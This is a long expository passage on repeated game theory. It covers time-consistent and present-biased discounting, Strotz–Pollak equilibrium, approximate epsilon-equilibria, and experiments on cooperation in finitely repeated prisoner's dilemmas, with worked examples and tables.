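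Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, show that a decision maker who may use a new list of weights at every stage is consistent exactly when each new list is a multiple of the original one from that stage on. The sum up to a fixed last stage meets this condition, but a sum over only the next few stages does not, because the end of the sum keeps moving. In their example, an agent counts only the current step and the next one. It can take a reward of 1/2 now or wait, and the reward rises to 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. At each step it prefers to wait for the slightly larger reward, so it waits forever and gets nothing. They also prove that small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in the weights, cannot cause losses this large.

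Experiments suggest that people do not all follow one of these patterns. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, asked students to choose between a payment at one date ($10 or $100) and a slightly different amount a week later. They chose once with the earlier payment due immediately and once with it due in four or five weeks. When those weeks had passed, they made the second choice again. Applying the same criterion afresh at every date corresponds to what Halevy calls time invariance. Stationarity means that postponing both payments equally does not change the choice between them. Halevy proves that any two of time invariance, stationarity and time consistency imply the third, so a person who always starts afresh is consistent exactly when their preferences are stationary.

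More than half of the students were consistent, but only three quarters of these made stationary choices. About half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences, so their changes of mind did not come from a preference for immediate payment. Some people's rankings evidently change with the date itself, for example because they need cash that week. These were individual choices about small sums, however, and provide little direct evidence of how people rank histories in a game.

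### Two rounds judged by the worst stage

The choice between the two rankings matters in the following example, which was constructed for this report. Two players play game A twice, and each values a history by its worst stage payoff. A player therefore values payoffs of 3 then 4 at 3, and payoffs of 4 then 1 at 1.

Suppose both players use the grim trigger. They cooperate in the first round, and in the second they cooperate if both cooperated in the first and defect otherwise. The table gives both players' values of the whole history, with first-round outcomes in rows and second-round outcomes in columns.

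| First round | Then C, C | Then C, D | Then D, C | Then D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3, 3 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| C, D | 0, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| D, C | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 | 1, 0 |
| D, D | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

With the inherited ranking, the players use these values in the second round. After mutual cooperation, a player who cooperates again has a value of 3. A player who defects gets a stage payoff of 4 but still has a value of 3, so defecting brings no gain.

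If player 1 cooperated and player 2 defected, both should now defect. Player 1 already has a stage payoff of 0, so nothing can change the value of the history for player 1, who is willing to defect. Player 2 gets a value of 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The same holds with the roles reversed if only player 1 defected. If both defected, each player gets a value of 1 by defecting again and 0 by cooperating.

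That leaves the first round. A player who defects there gets 4 but faces defection in the second round, so their value is at most 1, compared with 3 from cooperating. No player can gain by deviating after any of the five histories, so cooperation in both rounds is subgame perfect. The same argument works for any number of rounds, since a last-round defection cannot raise a worst payoff of 3.

With a fresh ranking, the second round is game A played once, so both players defect after every history. They can still cooperate in the first round, but only because defecting there would gain them nothing. Each will get 1 in the second round, so a player's worst payoff is 1 whether they get 3 or 4 in the first.

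The two results differ because a player's worst payoff so far limits the value of the whole history. If the worst payoff so far is m and the worst payoff still to come is v, the whole history is worth the smaller of m and v. Raising v never lowers that value, but raising it beyond m has no effect. Backward induction requires the last-stage gain from defecting to raise the value of the history, and under the inherited ranking it does not.

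Which ranking is more plausible depends on what the criterion describes. If a bank sets a firm's loan terms according to the firm's worst year on record, one bad year limits the terms the firm can get later, so the inherited ranking fits. If the criterion instead expresses caution about the future, the inherited ranking is less plausible, because it makes a player who once got 0 indifferent to all later payoffs, which few cautious people would accept.

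### A plan that fails when its time comes

A player with present bias multiplies all later payoffs by a number β below 1 and applies this rule afresh at every stage. The weights are 1, βδ, βδ², and so on, so the weight drops more between the current stage and the next than between any later pair of consecutive stages.

Take game B with β = 0.6 and δ = 1. The players cooperate until the last stage and then both choose E, but they defect at the last stage if anyone has defected before. A player planning ahead for the second-to-last stage compares 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 from cooperating with 4 + 1 = 5 from defecting. Both totals lie in the future, so the factor 0.6 applies to both and does not affect the comparison, and the player plans to cooperate.

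When the second-to-last stage arrives, its payoff counts in full. Cooperating is now worth 3 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 4.5 and defecting is worth 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6, so the player defects. Adding a second closing stage of E solves this.

| Closing stages of E | In advance: cooperate, defect | At the stage itself: cooperate, defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5, 5 | 4.5, 4.6 |
| 2 | 8, 6 | 6, 5.2 |

With m closing stages, a defector gains 1 once and loses 1.5 at each closing stage, so cooperation holds if 1.5 × 0.6 × m is at least 1. For a general β and δ = 1, the condition is β ≥ 2/(3m), so any positive β is enough if the closing phase is long enough. Under constant discounting with δ = 0.4, this threat cannot support cooperation however many closing stages there are, because constant discounting reduces the weight of the future again at every stage, while present bias reduces it only once.

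A single closing stage would also be enough if the punishment were harsher. If the players respond to defection by playing the randomised stage equilibrium of game B, which gives each of them about 0.71, defecting at the second-to-last stage is worth only 4 + 0.6 × 0.71 = 4.43.

Strotz distinguished two ways people deal with their own inconsistency. They may bind themselves in advance, as he did by having his nine-month salary paid over twelve months although he could have used the interest, or they may choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. In three stages of game B, a player at stage 1 would like the play C, C, E, worth 3 + 0.6 × 5.5 = 6.3. With the threat of mutual defection, the players can carry out only C, E, E, worth 6. If they could agree beforehand on an immediate fine of 0.1 for defecting, cooperation at stage 2 would be at least as good as defection, and they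 could follow the plan they prefer.

### Equilibrium among a player's successive selves

If a player's ranking changes over time, it is unclear which deviations an equilibrium should rule out. A player may want to follow a complicated plan but know they will abandon it halfway. Strotz's second strategy suggests treating the player at each stage as a separate decision maker, who controls only the current action and takes the later ones as given.

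A strategy profile is a Strotz–Pollak equilibrium if, after every history, no player can gain by changing only the current action when everyone, including the player's own later selves, then follows the profile. Gains are judged by the player's ranking at that point. *Repeated games with present-biased preferences* (Chade, Prokopovych and Smith, 2008) applies this concept to infinitely repeated games in which all players have the same β and δ and do not randomise. It compares the concept with a stricter requirement that no player can gain from any plan of deviations, also judged by the player's current ranking.

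A Strotz–Pollak equilibrium is a profile that passes the one-stage test. Whether passing it rules out every profitable plan of deviation depends on which ranking the players use. The proof of the one-stage deviation principle takes a profitable plan with as few changes as possible and undoes its last change. Under an inherited ranking, a last change that brings no gain in its subgame brings no gain in the whole history either, so the plan is still profitable without it, which contradicts the choice of a plan with the fewest changes. In a finite game without randomising, this argument needs only a transitive ranking, so it covers the worst-stage criterion. Under a fresh ranking, a player may value the last change when making the plan but not when the time comes to carry it out, so the proof fails unless the ranking is dynamically consistent.

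Chade and colleagues give an example of such a disagreement, with β = 1/3 and δ = 6/7. The stage game is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 1, mutual defection pays each 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player gets −1. The profile prescribes (C, D) twice, (D, C) once, and then permanent cooperation. If player 2 cooperates at the second stage instead of defecting, the players move straight to permanent cooperation.

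From the second stage on, player 2 gets 2, −1, 1, 1, … by following the profile and 1, 1, 1, 1, … by deviating, so following it gains one unit at the second stage and loses two at the third. At the second stage, player 2 gives the third-stage loss a weight of 1/3 × 6/7 = 2/7. The loss then counts as only 4/7 of the gain, and player 2 defects as prescribed. At the first stage, both the gain and the loss are in the future, and player 2 weights the third stage 6/7 as much as the second. The loss then counts as 2 × 6/7 = 12/7 of the gain, and player 2 would rather plan to cooperate at the second stage. The profile is a Strotz–Pollak equilibrium, but it fails the stricter requirement.

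The conflict arises because a deviation sacrifices something now and brings a reward later. Usually, though, the other players punish deviations later. Chade and colleagues say that a profile has the punishment property if a player's later payoffs are never higher after deviating than after following the profile. They prove that a Strotz–Pollak equilibrium with this property also meets the stricter requirement. Only an immediate gain can then make a deviation attractive, and the player values that gain most highly at the stage where it occurs. A player who would not deviate at that stage therefore has no reason to plan the deviation earlier.

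In the example, the players can instead respond to unexpected cooperation by player 2 with permanent defection. The path of play stays the same, and player 2 now agrees with it at every stage. Chade and colleagues show that, in general, every path of a Strotz–Pollak equilibrium is also the path of a profile that meets the stricter requirement, in which the others respond to any deviation with the equilibrium that is worst for the deviating player. A single decision maker cannot resolve the conflict this way, since no one else can adjust the consequences. The result also depends on the direction of the bias. If β is above 1, a later punishment counts for more when the time to defect arrives than it did in advance. A player may therefore plan to defect at a later stage and then decide against it, and Chade and colleagues note that there is no general way to remove this conflict.

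Even with a constant δ, a profile can pass the one-stage test in an endless game without being a subgame perfect equilibrium if payoffs have no lower limit. Obara and Park (2015), in *Repeated Games with General Discounting*, describe firms that can produce any quantity. Each keeps producing so much that it makes a loss, because any deviation would lead all firms to produce far more, and lose far more, in the next period. No single deviation is profitable, but each firm could do better by stopping production for good, so the profile is not subgame perfect. A limit on capacity rules out such cases.

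The one-stage test also leaves out part of Strotz's strategy. He wanted people to find the plans they would actually follow and then choose the best of them. A Strotz–Pollak equilibrium is a plan they would follow, but it need not be the best such plan. *A Time-Inconsistent Dynkin Game* (2021) applies this distinction to games where two players each decide when to stop. In what it calls a soft equilibrium, each player follows a plan that their own later selves will carry out, given what the other player does. In a sharp equilibrium, each player also chooses the best of these plans. Sharp equilibria are closer to the usual idea of a Nash equilibrium, since in a soft equilibrium a player may still gain by switching to a better plan that they would keep to.

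### What present bias does to the equilibrium payoffs

When game A is repeated forever, the threat of permanent defection sustains cooperation if the weight of the future is at least 1/2. With present bias, this weight is βδ/(1 − δ). If β = 0.6, δ must be at least about 0.45, compared with 1/3 without the bias.

Chade and colleagues define the effective discount factor as the constant factor that gives the future the same total weight as present-biased preferences do. It equals βδ/(1 − δ + βδ), which is about 0.84 for β = 0.6 and δ = 0.9. If the players see a common random draw at each stage, every equilibrium payoff under present bias is also an equilibrium payoff for players who discount at this constant rate. More generally, if β falls and δ rises with the effective factor unchanged, the set of equilibrium payoffs can shrink but not grow, so the total weight of the future does not determine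 that set.

The reason is that a punishment looks less severe in advance. Suppose that δ is close to 1, β is 0.6, and a player must accept a loss of 1 now as part of a punishment. The player accepts only if the later stages bring at least 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 more in total than they would after a refusal. One stage earlier, the loss and the reward both lie ahead and count equally, so accepting looks about 0.67 better than refusing. A reward just large enough to make the player accept the punishment when it comes therefore also makes the punishment a weaker deterrent beforehand.

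As a result, making players more patient can remove some equilibrium payoffs. Chade and colleagues construct a game with δ = 0.7 in which this happens when β rises from 11/21 to 12/21. With constant discounting and a common random draw, by contrast, more patient players have at least as many equilibrium payoffs. The payoffs below are weighted averages, with weights that add up to 1.

In this game, the harshest available threat gives player 2 a payoff of 2/11 at every stage. Player 2's lowest equilibrium payoff comes from accepting −1 once in return for 1 at every later stage. With β = 11/21, the future has a weight of 0.55, and accepting is worth −0.45 + 0.55 = 0.1. Refusing gives 0 now and 2/11 at every later stage, which is also worth 0.55 × 2/11 = 0.1, so player 2 is just willing to accept. With β = 12/21, the weight of the future rises to 4/7 and refusing is worth 4/7 × 2/11 ≈ 0.104,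 so player 2 will no longer accept an equilibrium worth only 0.1.

Player 2's payoff of 0.1 is lower than 2/11 (about 0.18), but the players do not use it as a threat because player 2 values it at −0.3 + 0.7 = 0.4 at the preceding stage. This makes it a milder threat than 2/11. With constant discounting, the two valuations would be the same.

This reversal cannot happen if a pure-strategy stage equilibrium gives every player their minmax payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the players can always threaten mutual defection, and raising β or δ never removes an equilibrium payoff. Chade and colleagues also point out that a folk theorem still holds as β and δ both approach 1, with pure-strategy minmax payoffs.

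If β stays fixed and only δ approaches 1, the threats can remain weaker. Obara and Park study symmetric games in which all players choose the same action after every history, with any list of weights that the players apply afresh at each stage. For some kinds of present bias, including the β–δ form, the harshest punishment leaves even very patient players with more than the minmax payoff. For some kinds of future bias, in which players give later payoffs more weight when a stage arrives than they did in advance, it leaves them with less. Future bias reverses the calculation above, since a player who would accept a loss of 1 for a later reward of 0.8 when the stage arrives regards the combination as a loss in advance.

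The bias also affects the form of the harshest punishment. With future bias, it consists of several bad stages in a row followed by good ones, while with present bias it may have to cycle between better and worse stages. On the best equilibrium path, the players choose the same action at every stage, whatever the bias.

Bernergård's *Folk Theorems for Present-Biased Players* extends the standard folk theorems to a more general form of present bias, in which the discount factor between two successive stages is higher the further away they are. Kim and Li (2022) give a folk theorem for time-dependent discounting, and Cheng, McDonald and Ye (2023) study cartels whose present-biased members see only imperfect public signals.

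### Discount factors that depend on what happens

Strotz's argument assumes that a payoff's weight depends only on its distance in time. A player can also be dynamically consistent without a constant discount factor if the weight of the future depends on the players' actions. Kochov and Song (2023), in *Intertemporal Hedging and Trade in Repeated Games with Recursive Utility*, study endless games in which a player's value of a path is

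v(a₁, a₂, a₃, …) = g(a₁) + δ(a₁) v(a₂, a₃, …)

Here g(a₁) is the stage payoff from the current actions, and δ(a₁) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that depends on them. The value of the whole path rises whenever the value of the remaining path rises, so the inherited and fresh rankings agree after every history, and no player wants to revise a plan.

Dynamic consistency alone does not guarantee that players always defect when game A is repeated. In another constructed example, two players play game A four times. A player's discount factor is 0.5 after a stage payoff of 4 and 0.9 otherwise, as if a windfall made people care less about the future. Both players still defect in the last three stages, which together are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 to each of them. At the first stage, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 + 0.9 × 2.71 = 5.44 by cooperating and 4 + 0.5 × 2.71 = 5.36 by defecting.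 Mutual cooperation at the first stage is therefore part of a subgame perfect equilibrium, and so is mutual defection.

The players' first-stage actions don't change the future, but they determine how much weight it gets. Strict separability fails, since raising the first-stage payoff from 3 to 4 makes the whole history worse. Backward induction can still start at the last stage, but at earlier stages the gain from defecting is no longer constant.

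In Kochov and Song's infinitely repeated games, players with identical preferences can come to differ in patience because they receive different outcomes. They can then trade payoffs over time, as Lehrer and Pauzner's players do. The players may also care about how risks are spread over time. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma they toss a coin to decide between mutual cooperation and player 2 exploiting player 1. They can toss it once and keep the result forever, or toss it again at every stage. The two methods have the same expected value if the discount factor is constant, but usually not if it depends on outcomes.

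If players are more patient when they receive better outcomes, they prefer the single toss. But player 1 will not accept a result that means being exploited forever, whatever the punishment for refusing and however patient the players are. Kochov and Song show that with these preferences, permanent mutual cooperation is the only efficient outcome of the prisoner's dilemma that a subgame perfect equilibrium can support, because any other would leave one player with less than the minmax value at some point.

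If players are less patient when they receive better outcomes, they prefer a new toss at every stage, which spreads the risk. They can then reach higher payoffs than mixtures of the stage outcomes would give, and taking turns exploiting each other can be efficient. A player who falls behind becomes more patient and so gives more weight to later payoffs, which makes such arrangements easier to sustain. Kochov and Song show that it is enough to check at the start of the game that each player wants to take part.

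They also prove a folk theorem for these preferences. Sufficiently patient players can support any path of play that gives each of them more than the minmax value after every history. The theorem assumes players can observe the probabilities with which others randomise. Kochov and Song address the case in which they cannot in *The Folk Theorem with Endogenous Discounting and Unobservable Mixtures* (2025).

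## Ignoring small losses: approximate equilibrium

In 100 stages of game A under the simple sum, subgame perfection rules out cooperation altogether, but the players could cooperate if they ignored a small gain. Suppose both follow the grim trigger. As in the three-stage version, the most that either can gain after any history is one unit, by defecting at the last stage. This defection raises a player's total from 300 to 301 and the average from 3 to 3.01.

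Radner (1980), in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, proposed accepting profiles of this kind. A profile is an ε-equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by switching to another strategy, and a perfect ε-equilibrium if the same holds after every history. If players measure gains by the average payoff over the whole game, the grim trigger in game A is a perfect ε-equilibrium whenever T is at least 1/ε. For example, a tolerance of 0.01 requires at least 100 stages.

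The definition compares whole strategies, so it counts a player's small losses together. Unconditional cooperation by both players, for example, passes the one-stage test with a tolerance of 0.01, but it is not a 0.01-equilibrium because either player could gain far more than that by defecting at every stage.

### Cartels in a finite industry

Radner studied Cournot's 1838 model of an industry, in which firms that make the same product each choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. In the stage equilibrium no firm can raise its profit by changing its output alone, but all the firms would earn more if they jointly produced less. Radner had the firms meet a finite number of times and assumed that each would accept a profit close to the best it could get. If the industry lasts long enough compared with the number of firms, there are equilibria in which a cartel survives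 for any given length of time. If the number of firms is large compared with the industry's lifetime, all equilibria are close to the competitive outcome.

Game A has equilibria like those in the first result. Both players cooperate through stage k and defect afterward, but if anyone defects earlier, both defect from then on. The only profitable deviation is to defect at stage k, which gains 1, or 0.01 per stage in a 100-stage game. With a tolerance of 0.01, k can therefore be any number from 0 to 100. Approximate equilibrium thus permits cooperation for any number of stages but does not predict it.

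A simple market shows why the number of firms matters. Suppose the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. The firms in a cartel share a profit of 1/4 per stage. A firm that deviates gains once, then at every later stage loses the difference between its cartel profit and its profit in the stage equilibrium.

| Firms | One-stage gain from deviating | Loss at each later stage | Later stages needed to outweigh the gain |
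|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.051 | 0.017 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.061 | 0.0024 | 26 |

As the number of firms grows, each firm's share of the cartel profit shrinks, but its gain from raising output above the cartel level does not. With 100 firms and ten stages, a firm that deviates in the first stage raises its average profit per stage from 0.0025 to about 0.0065. The cartel would therefore last only if each firm ignored a gain larger than its whole cartel profit. The stage equilibrium with 100 firms has a price of about 0.01, close to the competitive price of 0.

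### How small the tolerance can be

A fixed tolerance for the average loss allows a larger total loss as the game gets longer. With ε = 0.01, a player in a million stages of game A may pass up 10,000 units. Benoît and Krishna therefore also consider a limit Ω on the *total* loss. They criticize this limit too, because a loss that is small compared with the whole game's payoff may be large compared with what remains near the end. In game A, a loss of 1 is small compared with a total payoff of 300, but it is a third of what a cooperating player gets at the last stage.

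Their theorem requires a profile to meet both standards. Each stage game has a single number Ω that works for every positive ε. As T grows and δ approaches 1, profiles with a total loss of at most Ω and an average loss of at most ε can reach all the payoffs the folk theorem allows.

The proof uses an end-game with a threat. In game A with Ω = 1, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are acceptable at the last stage, and their payoffs differ by 2 for each player. The last stage then works like the closing stage of game B, so the players need the tolerance only to make the last stages acceptable.

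With Ω below 1, this fails if the players in game A do not randomise. Cooperating at the last stage lowers a player's payoff by exactly 1, which is more than they tolerate, so both defect there and, by backward induction, at every earlier stage. This limit on Ω exists because a player must either cooperate fully or not at all. If players can choose how much to cooperate, any positive Ω is enough. Benoît and Krishna credit this result to Chou and Geanakoplos. It covers stage games with a continuum of actions and an equilibrium that leaves all players worse off than they could be.

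In the contribution game from the discussion of vanishing continuation chances, giving s lowers a player's own payoff by s² and raises the other's by s, so both players would do best if each contributed 0.5. Suppose there is no discounting and both players stop contributing forever if either departs from the plan. At the last stage, a player gains s² by withholding a contribution of s, so a tolerance of Ω allows a contribution of up to √Ω. At the stage before, a player who contributes nothing also loses the benefit of cooperating at the last stage. Going back from the last stage, the largest contribution at each stage is the square root of the one at the next stage, until it reaches 0.5.

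| Tolerated total loss | Last stage | 2nd to last | 3rd to last | 4th to last | 5th to last | 6th to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.000000000001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.5 |

With a tolerance of a millionth, the players cooperate fully at all but the last four stages, and reducing the tolerance by a factor of a million changes this only to the last five. Conlon (1996), in *Cooperation for pennies*, proves that this is typical of finitely repeated smooth games. Very small tolerances support full cooperation until very near the end, and the size of the tolerance hardly affects behaviour even there.

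Game A itself becomes continuous if the players can observe the probabilities with which others randomise. A player who cooperates with probability p against an opponent who cooperates with probability q has an expected payoff of 1 − p + 3q. If players ignore total losses of up to 0.01, both can cooperate with probability 0.01 at the last stage. Counting backwards from there, they can cooperate with probabilities of 0.03, 0.09, 0.27 and 0.81 at the four preceding stages, and with certainty at every earlier stage.

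The results differ in what the tolerance may depend on. Radner allows any positive average loss if the game is long enough, and the total loss that players overlook may grow with the game's length. Benoît and Krishna fix the total loss at a level that depends only on the stage game. Chou and Geanakoplos allow any positive total, and Conlon found that its size makes little difference in smooth games.

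### When the loss is measured

With discounting, the size of a loss depends on the stage at which the player evaluates it. Suppose players with δ = 0.95 play game A for 100 stages and follow the grim trigger. The gain of 1 from defecting at the last stage is worth 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.006 at stage 1, about 0.08 at stage 50, 0.6 at stage 90 and 1 at stage 100.

In *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003) distinguish two versions of approximate perfection. In an *ex ante* perfect ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating after any history, with the gain discounted back to the start of the game. Radner used this version. In a *contemporaneous* perfect ε-equilibrium, the gain is instead measured when the player deviates. Every contemporaneous equilibrium is also an ex ante one, and the two versions coincide without discounting.

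With a tolerance of 0.01, the grim trigger in the example is an ex ante equilibrium but not a contemporaneous one. If players do not randomise, mutual defection is the only contemporaneous equilibrium for any tolerance below 1, however long the game lasts. The ex ante version also rules out cooperation if the tolerance is below 0.006, but allows it again if the game is longer. Mailath and colleagues prove that, if players do not randomise, both versions reduce to exact subgame perfection in any given finite game once the tolerance is small enough. Radner could obtain cooperation for arbitrarily small tolerances because he let the number of stages grow as the tolerance fell.

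The ex ante version allows some strange behaviour. In one of their examples, a single player may continue or stop in each period. Continuing gives a payoff of 0, and stopping gives −1 and ends the game. With δ = 0.95 and a tolerance of 0.01, a plan to continue for 90 periods and then stop is an ex ante equilibrium, because the loss of 1, discounted to the start, is less than 0.01. But a player who reached that point would prefer to continue. The only contemporaneous equilibrium with a tolerance below 1 is to continue forever.

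In another example, which resembles the centipede game, two players share a surplus that grows at the rate at which they discount it, and each can take it or pass. If only one takes it, that player gets half of the surplus and the other gets nothing. If both take it at once, they first pay a cost of 1 and then split the rest equally. Suppose they plan to pass for a long time and then take together. A player who takes one period earlier avoids the shared cost. This gain is always δ/2 when measured at the time of taking, or 0.475 with δ = 0.95, but it is close to 0 when discounted to the start of the game. For any positive tolerance, a long enough wait is therefore an ex ante equilibrium. For a tolerance below δ/2, the only contemporaneous equilibrium without randomising is for both players to take the surplus immediately.

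This difference is a matter of dynamic consistency. The ex ante version measures a loss relative to the whole history, as an inherited ranking does, while the contemporaneous version measures it from the current stage onward. With a constant δ, the two rankings order a player's options the same way but differ in the size of the payoff gaps between them, and approximate equilibrium compares those gaps with a fixed tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, a player accepts cooperation at stage 100 when judging from stage 1 but not when judging from stage 100.

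The ex ante version can also be described as a tolerance that grows during the game. Discounting a loss at stage t by δ^(t−1) and comparing it with 0.01 is the same as comparing the undiscounted loss with 0.01/δ^(t−1). In the example, players tolerate a loss of 0.01 at stage 1, of 1 at about stage 91, and of 1.6 at stage 100. It is hard to see why players should become so much more careless as the end approaches.

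Even without discounting, if players judge by averages, it matters which stages they average over. Mailath and colleagues note that Radner also defined a version in which a player averages only the payoffs of the current and later stages. Defecting in game A then gains 1 divided by the number of stages left, including the current one. With 100 stages and a tolerance of 0.1, players who do not randomise must defect in the last nine stages, where the gain is at least 1/9, but can cooperate in the first 91. The length of this final phase does not depend on T, so in a game of 1,000 stages they can cooperate in the first 991.

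Mailath and colleagues prefer the contemporaneous version because it is useful when a model's payoffs may be slightly wrong. They prove that every subgame perfect equilibrium of a game with nearly the same stage payoffs is a contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium of the model, with an ε that depends on the size of the error. Conversely, every contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium without randomising is an exact subgame perfect equilibrium of some game whose stage payoffs differ by less than about ε/2. In game A, cooperation to the end becomes an exact equilibrium if the last stage pays 3.5 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation and 3.5 instead of 4 for a lone defection. No smaller error would be enough. The ex ante version can't be interpreted this way, though theorists use it to pass from finite games to infinite ones.

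Another way to relax subgame perfection is to let players disregard very unlikely histories. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) does this for infinitely repeated discounted games in which players see each other's actions but not the probabilities behind them.

### Why ignore a gain that is certain?

At the last stage of game A, defecting gives a player 4 instead of 3, and nobody can respond. It seems odd to call that gain small just because the previous 99 stages went well. Someone who has earned 300 dollars in a day will usually still pick up a dollar from the floor.

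One reply is that acting on a gain may take money or effort. A firm will not change its prices if the gain is less than the cost of printing new price lists. But then the firm is maximising exactly, and the model has left out the printing cost. The reply fits price changes better than a choice between two buttons, where defecting is no more work than cooperating.

The argument about misspecified payoffs assumes that the player takes every gain and uses the tolerance to allow for the theorist's error. The theorist may have the payoffs slightly wrong, perhaps because the player dislikes betraying a partner. This is reasonable for small errors, but in game A the error has to be half a unit, when payoffs range from 0 to 4.

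The objection is much weaker when players can choose how much to cooperate. In the contribution game with a tolerance of a millionth, no player ever passes up more than a millionth of a unit, even when judging at the last stage, and few people would look for so small a gain.

Another response starts from the fact that players do not know when the others will defect. Suppose two players play game A for 100 stages, and each plans to cooperate through some stage, as long as the other does, and to defect afterwards. The table shows a player's total loss compared with the best reply to the other's plan.

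| Player cooperates through stage | Other stops after stage 0 | Other stops after stage 50 | Other never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98 | 198 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 98 |
| 99 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The best reply is always to defect one stage before the other player does. A player who waits too long loses at most 2 units, one by missing the chance to defect first and one by cooperating against a defector. A player who defects too early loses 2 units for every stage of cooperation missed. Waiting until near the end is therefore never far from the best reply, whatever the other player does. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, draw this argument from a 1986 paper by Radner and call late defection nearly dominant.

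The reply explains why players might wait, but not why they would cooperate at the last stage. Cooperating through stage 99 is at least as good as cooperating through stage 100 against every plan in the table, and better against some. If everyone reasons this way, cooperating through stage 98 looks better than cooperating through stage 99, and the usual induction can begin again. Each further step gains one unit if the player has guessed the other's plan correctly, but may lose more if the other would have waited longer. Experiments are needed to find out how far people actually take the induction.

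### Cutting one minute into more stages

Friedman and Oprea had students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, play a prisoner's dilemma in 60-second periods. Mutual cooperation for the whole period paid each player 10 points, worth 50 cents, and a player who cooperated against a defector got 0. A lone defector got 14 or 18 points and mutual defection paid 4 or 8, so there were four versions of the game. The computer chose the starting actions at random. The students played 32 periods and changed partners after each one.

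In the continuous sessions, players could switch between cooperation and defection at any time and saw the other's choice immediately. In other sessions the minute had eight equal stages, and players learned the other's choice at the end of each stage. In a third set they learned it only at the end of the minute, which amounts to playing the game once. The table gives the median rate of mutual cooperation from period 13 on.

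| Lone defector gets | Mutual defection pays | Continuous | Eight stages | One stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

In the continuous sessions, the median pair reached mutual cooperation within five seconds and kept it up until the last few seconds. In almost half of the cases, neither player broke off mutual cooperation. When someone did defect, the other player typically responded within about 0.6 seconds, so the defector gained little. In most cases, a player who defected before the last ten seconds soon returned to cooperation.

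Further sessions used the version with payoffs of 18 and 4 and varied the number of stages within the minute from 2 to 60. The total payoff for cooperating throughout was always 10 points, so a single defection could gain less when the stages were shorter. With n stages, a player who waits until the end to defect loses at most (18 + 4 − 10)/n = 12/n points compared with the best reply.

Friedman and Oprea also predicted how long cooperation would last. A player who defects first gains about 18/n points before the other can respond, but gives up 10 − 4 = 6 points per minute for as long as cooperation would otherwise have continued. If the others' planned defection times are spread evenly over a final part of the minute, defecting at the start of that part is exactly as good as waiting if the part lasts 2 × 18/(6n) = 6/n minutes. Cooperation in a pair ends when the first player defects, so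 the median time at which it ends is about 1 − 4.24/n of the way through the minute.

| Stages in the minute | Length of a stage | Largest loss from waiting | Predicted median cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 seconds | 6 points | 0% |
| 4 | 15 seconds | 3 points | 0% |
| 8 | 7.5 seconds | 1.5 points | 47% |
| 15 | 4 seconds | 0.8 points | 72% |
| 30 | 2 seconds | 0.4 points | 86% |
| 60 | 1 second | 0.2 points | 93% |

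The observed cooperation rates followed these predictions closely. Cooperation never developed with two or four stages, and with 60 stages it came close to the level of the continuous sessions. Exact subgame perfection predicts permanent defection in every row. Cooperation was higher when the chain of backward induction was longer, as one would expect if players respond to the size of the possible loss.

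Friedman and Oprea note that their formula comes from one of many classes of ε-equilibria. They chose that class to match behaviour in the first sessions, so the formula's success there is weak evidence for it. The sessions with different numbers of stages are a better test because the prediction came first. Those sessions still do not show that players knowingly passed up gains, because shorter stages also reduce the loss from offering cooperation to see whether the other player responds.

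### Learning to defect earlier

If people tolerated small losses permanently, experience should not make them defect sooner. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether it does. To find out why, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, re-analysed the data of five earlier studies with 340 participants and ran a larger experiment of their own.

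Students at New York University played a finite prisoner's dilemma of either four or eight stages 20 to 30 times in a row, each time with a new randomly chosen partner. Mutual cooperation gave each player 51 points and mutual defection 39. In the easy version, a lone defector got 63 and the other player 22. In the difficult version, they got 87 and 5. For each game, Embrey and colleagues calculated the probability a player must assign to the other following the grim trigger, rather than always defecting, for the grim trigger to be as good as permanent defection. The table compares this probability with the cooperation rates in the first and second halves of the experiment.

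| Game | Belief needed | First stage, games 1–15 | First stage, games 16–30 | Last stage, games 1–15 | Last stage, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 stages | 100% | 29% | 20% | 4% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 stages | 41% | 49% | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 stages | 41% | 49% | 45% | 10% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 stages | 19% | 80% | 88% | 9% | 3% |

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that cooperating requires the same belief about the partner in the difficult game with eight stages as in the easy game with four. Cooperation at the first stage was similar in both, although the longer game requires twice as many steps of backward induction. They conclude that a longer game encourages cooperation mainly because it makes cooperation more valuable. The difficulty of reasoning through more stages seems to matter little. In game A, the required probability of meeting a cooperative partner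 is 1/(2T − 2), which is one half for two stages but only about 0.5% for 100. A player who starts by cooperating in the long game need not be ignoring any loss, because even a slight chance of meeting such a partner makes it worthwhile.

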